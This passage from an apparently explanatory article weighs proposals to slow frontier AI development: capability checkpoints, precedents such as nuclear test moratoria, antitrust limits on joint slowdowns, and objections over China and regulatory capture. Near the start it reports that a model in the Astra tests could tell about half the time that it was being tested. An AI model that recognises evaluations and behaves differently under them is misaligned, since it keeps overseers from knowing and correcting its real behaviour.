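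NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a related proposal for checkpoints, where a model that reached a set capability could advance only with evidence of particular safety properties. A fixed term can expire before anyone has solved the problem. Checkpoints address that weakness, but nobody has yet agreed on what evidence would be enough. OpenAI would start with evidence on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The Astra tests suggest that this is already hard, since the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

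No single earlier case resembles AI in every respect.

| Feature of AI in late 2026 | Closest earlier case | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| A few rivals, months apart | Nuclear test halt, 1958–61 | The American rivals are companies with customers and shareholders |
| Value that depends on future growth | The UAE's growing capacity inside OPEC | Holding back does not raise the price of oil or anything like it |
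| Chinese developers competing for the same users | Brewers outside the liquor advertising ban | They are behind, and governments can restrict their chips |
| Published model weights | Heritable editing, which one clinic can do | Training a frontier model still takes vast resources |
| Training hidden inside ordinary data centres | Subcritical nuclear experiments | Evaluators can work inside the companies |
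| Suppliers and investors who profit from progress | Private backers of embryo editing | A few suppliers could stop the work if they chose |
| Permitted work that leads towards the halted work | Mirror-image molecules | The permitted work already earns billions |
| Safety as the condition for restarting | The 2015 statement on edited babies | Anthropic has set a month for its decision |

### Whether competitors may slow down together

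A joint slowdown is legally risky in the United States because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they had good effects. They judge others, including many technical standards, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise by several companies to delay training could fall into either group. It would limit what they sell, but the product doesn't exist yet and the purpose of the delay is safety.

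In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of professional engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. AI companies could distinguish their case by agreeing on a safety test that each may pass at its own speed. An agreement not to train larger models before a certain date would be harder to defend.

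Companies face much less legal difficulty when they act alone. Anthropic can delay its training, OpenAI can publish its perplexity figures, and both can admit evaluators. As with the soy pact, the most effective kind of agreement is also the kind that most resembles a cartel. Amodei wrote in September that "some forms of coordination that would be impactful for pacing are legally challenging" and would need government support. Infobae and NDTV Profit describe this support as an exemption from competition law for cooperation on safety.

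Congress could pass such an exemption, but it would need narrow limits, and probably an official at the meetings, because rivals that meet to discuss their pace could also discuss prices. The Justice Department can also tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but that would not stop private lawsuits. The White House accord provides no exemption, because a president cannot change a statute by signing an agreement with companies. A law that required every developer to wait would avoid most of the problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. This is one advantage of the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November.

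### The dispute over whether the precedents apply

Infobae reports that Amodei compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and that he thinks such a limit is only just possible. Those two governments could count many of each other's missile launchers by satellite. Nobody can yet count training runs that way, so the comparison supports his call for evaluators better than it supports an early agreement with China.

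Alberto compares the dispute to the one between President Truman and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and later wanted the weapons controlled. He expects governments that see AI as a source of power to overrule companies that fear it. If he is right, the scientific pauses are poor precedents, because no government thought that gene splicing in 1974 or bird flu experiments in 2012 would decide which country dominated the world. This objection applies less to the nuclear moratoria, which did concern that kind of power. Some have lasted about thirty years, but the countries observing them already had working weapons.

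A moratorium also depends on whether the companies would want to halt even if everyone joined. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns competition. The other two would still apply if every developer stopped, so better verification would not answer them. Thezvi wants Amodei to say directly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes that he would not. If that is right, Anthropic could be willing to join an agreement to slow down but unwilling to join a moratorium. OpenAI's statement allows for a stricter position, because Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but they do not say that they face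 that choice now.

Opponents of any slowdown emphasise the harm that waiting could do. Amodei gives them a powerful example in his September essay: his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. If faster AI research led to such cures sooner, even a short halt could result in deaths. Supporters of a halt reply that existing models can already do much of this work. Both claims depend on how much the next generation of models would add, which nobody can measure before building them.

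Others object mainly because of China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who argued in September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge, since it binds no rival and the loss falls on Anthropic. But the delay is six weeks, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

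The charge of self-interest is stronger against the proposed law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let established developers write the regulations and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would supervise officials with the power to switch off an AI company. A rule that applies only above a high capability threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it would begin to apply to a new competitor just as that competitor became a threat to the leaders. A company worth $1.3 trillion could probably bear the cost of audits and a 90-day wait more easily than a challenger with one product and a year of funding left.
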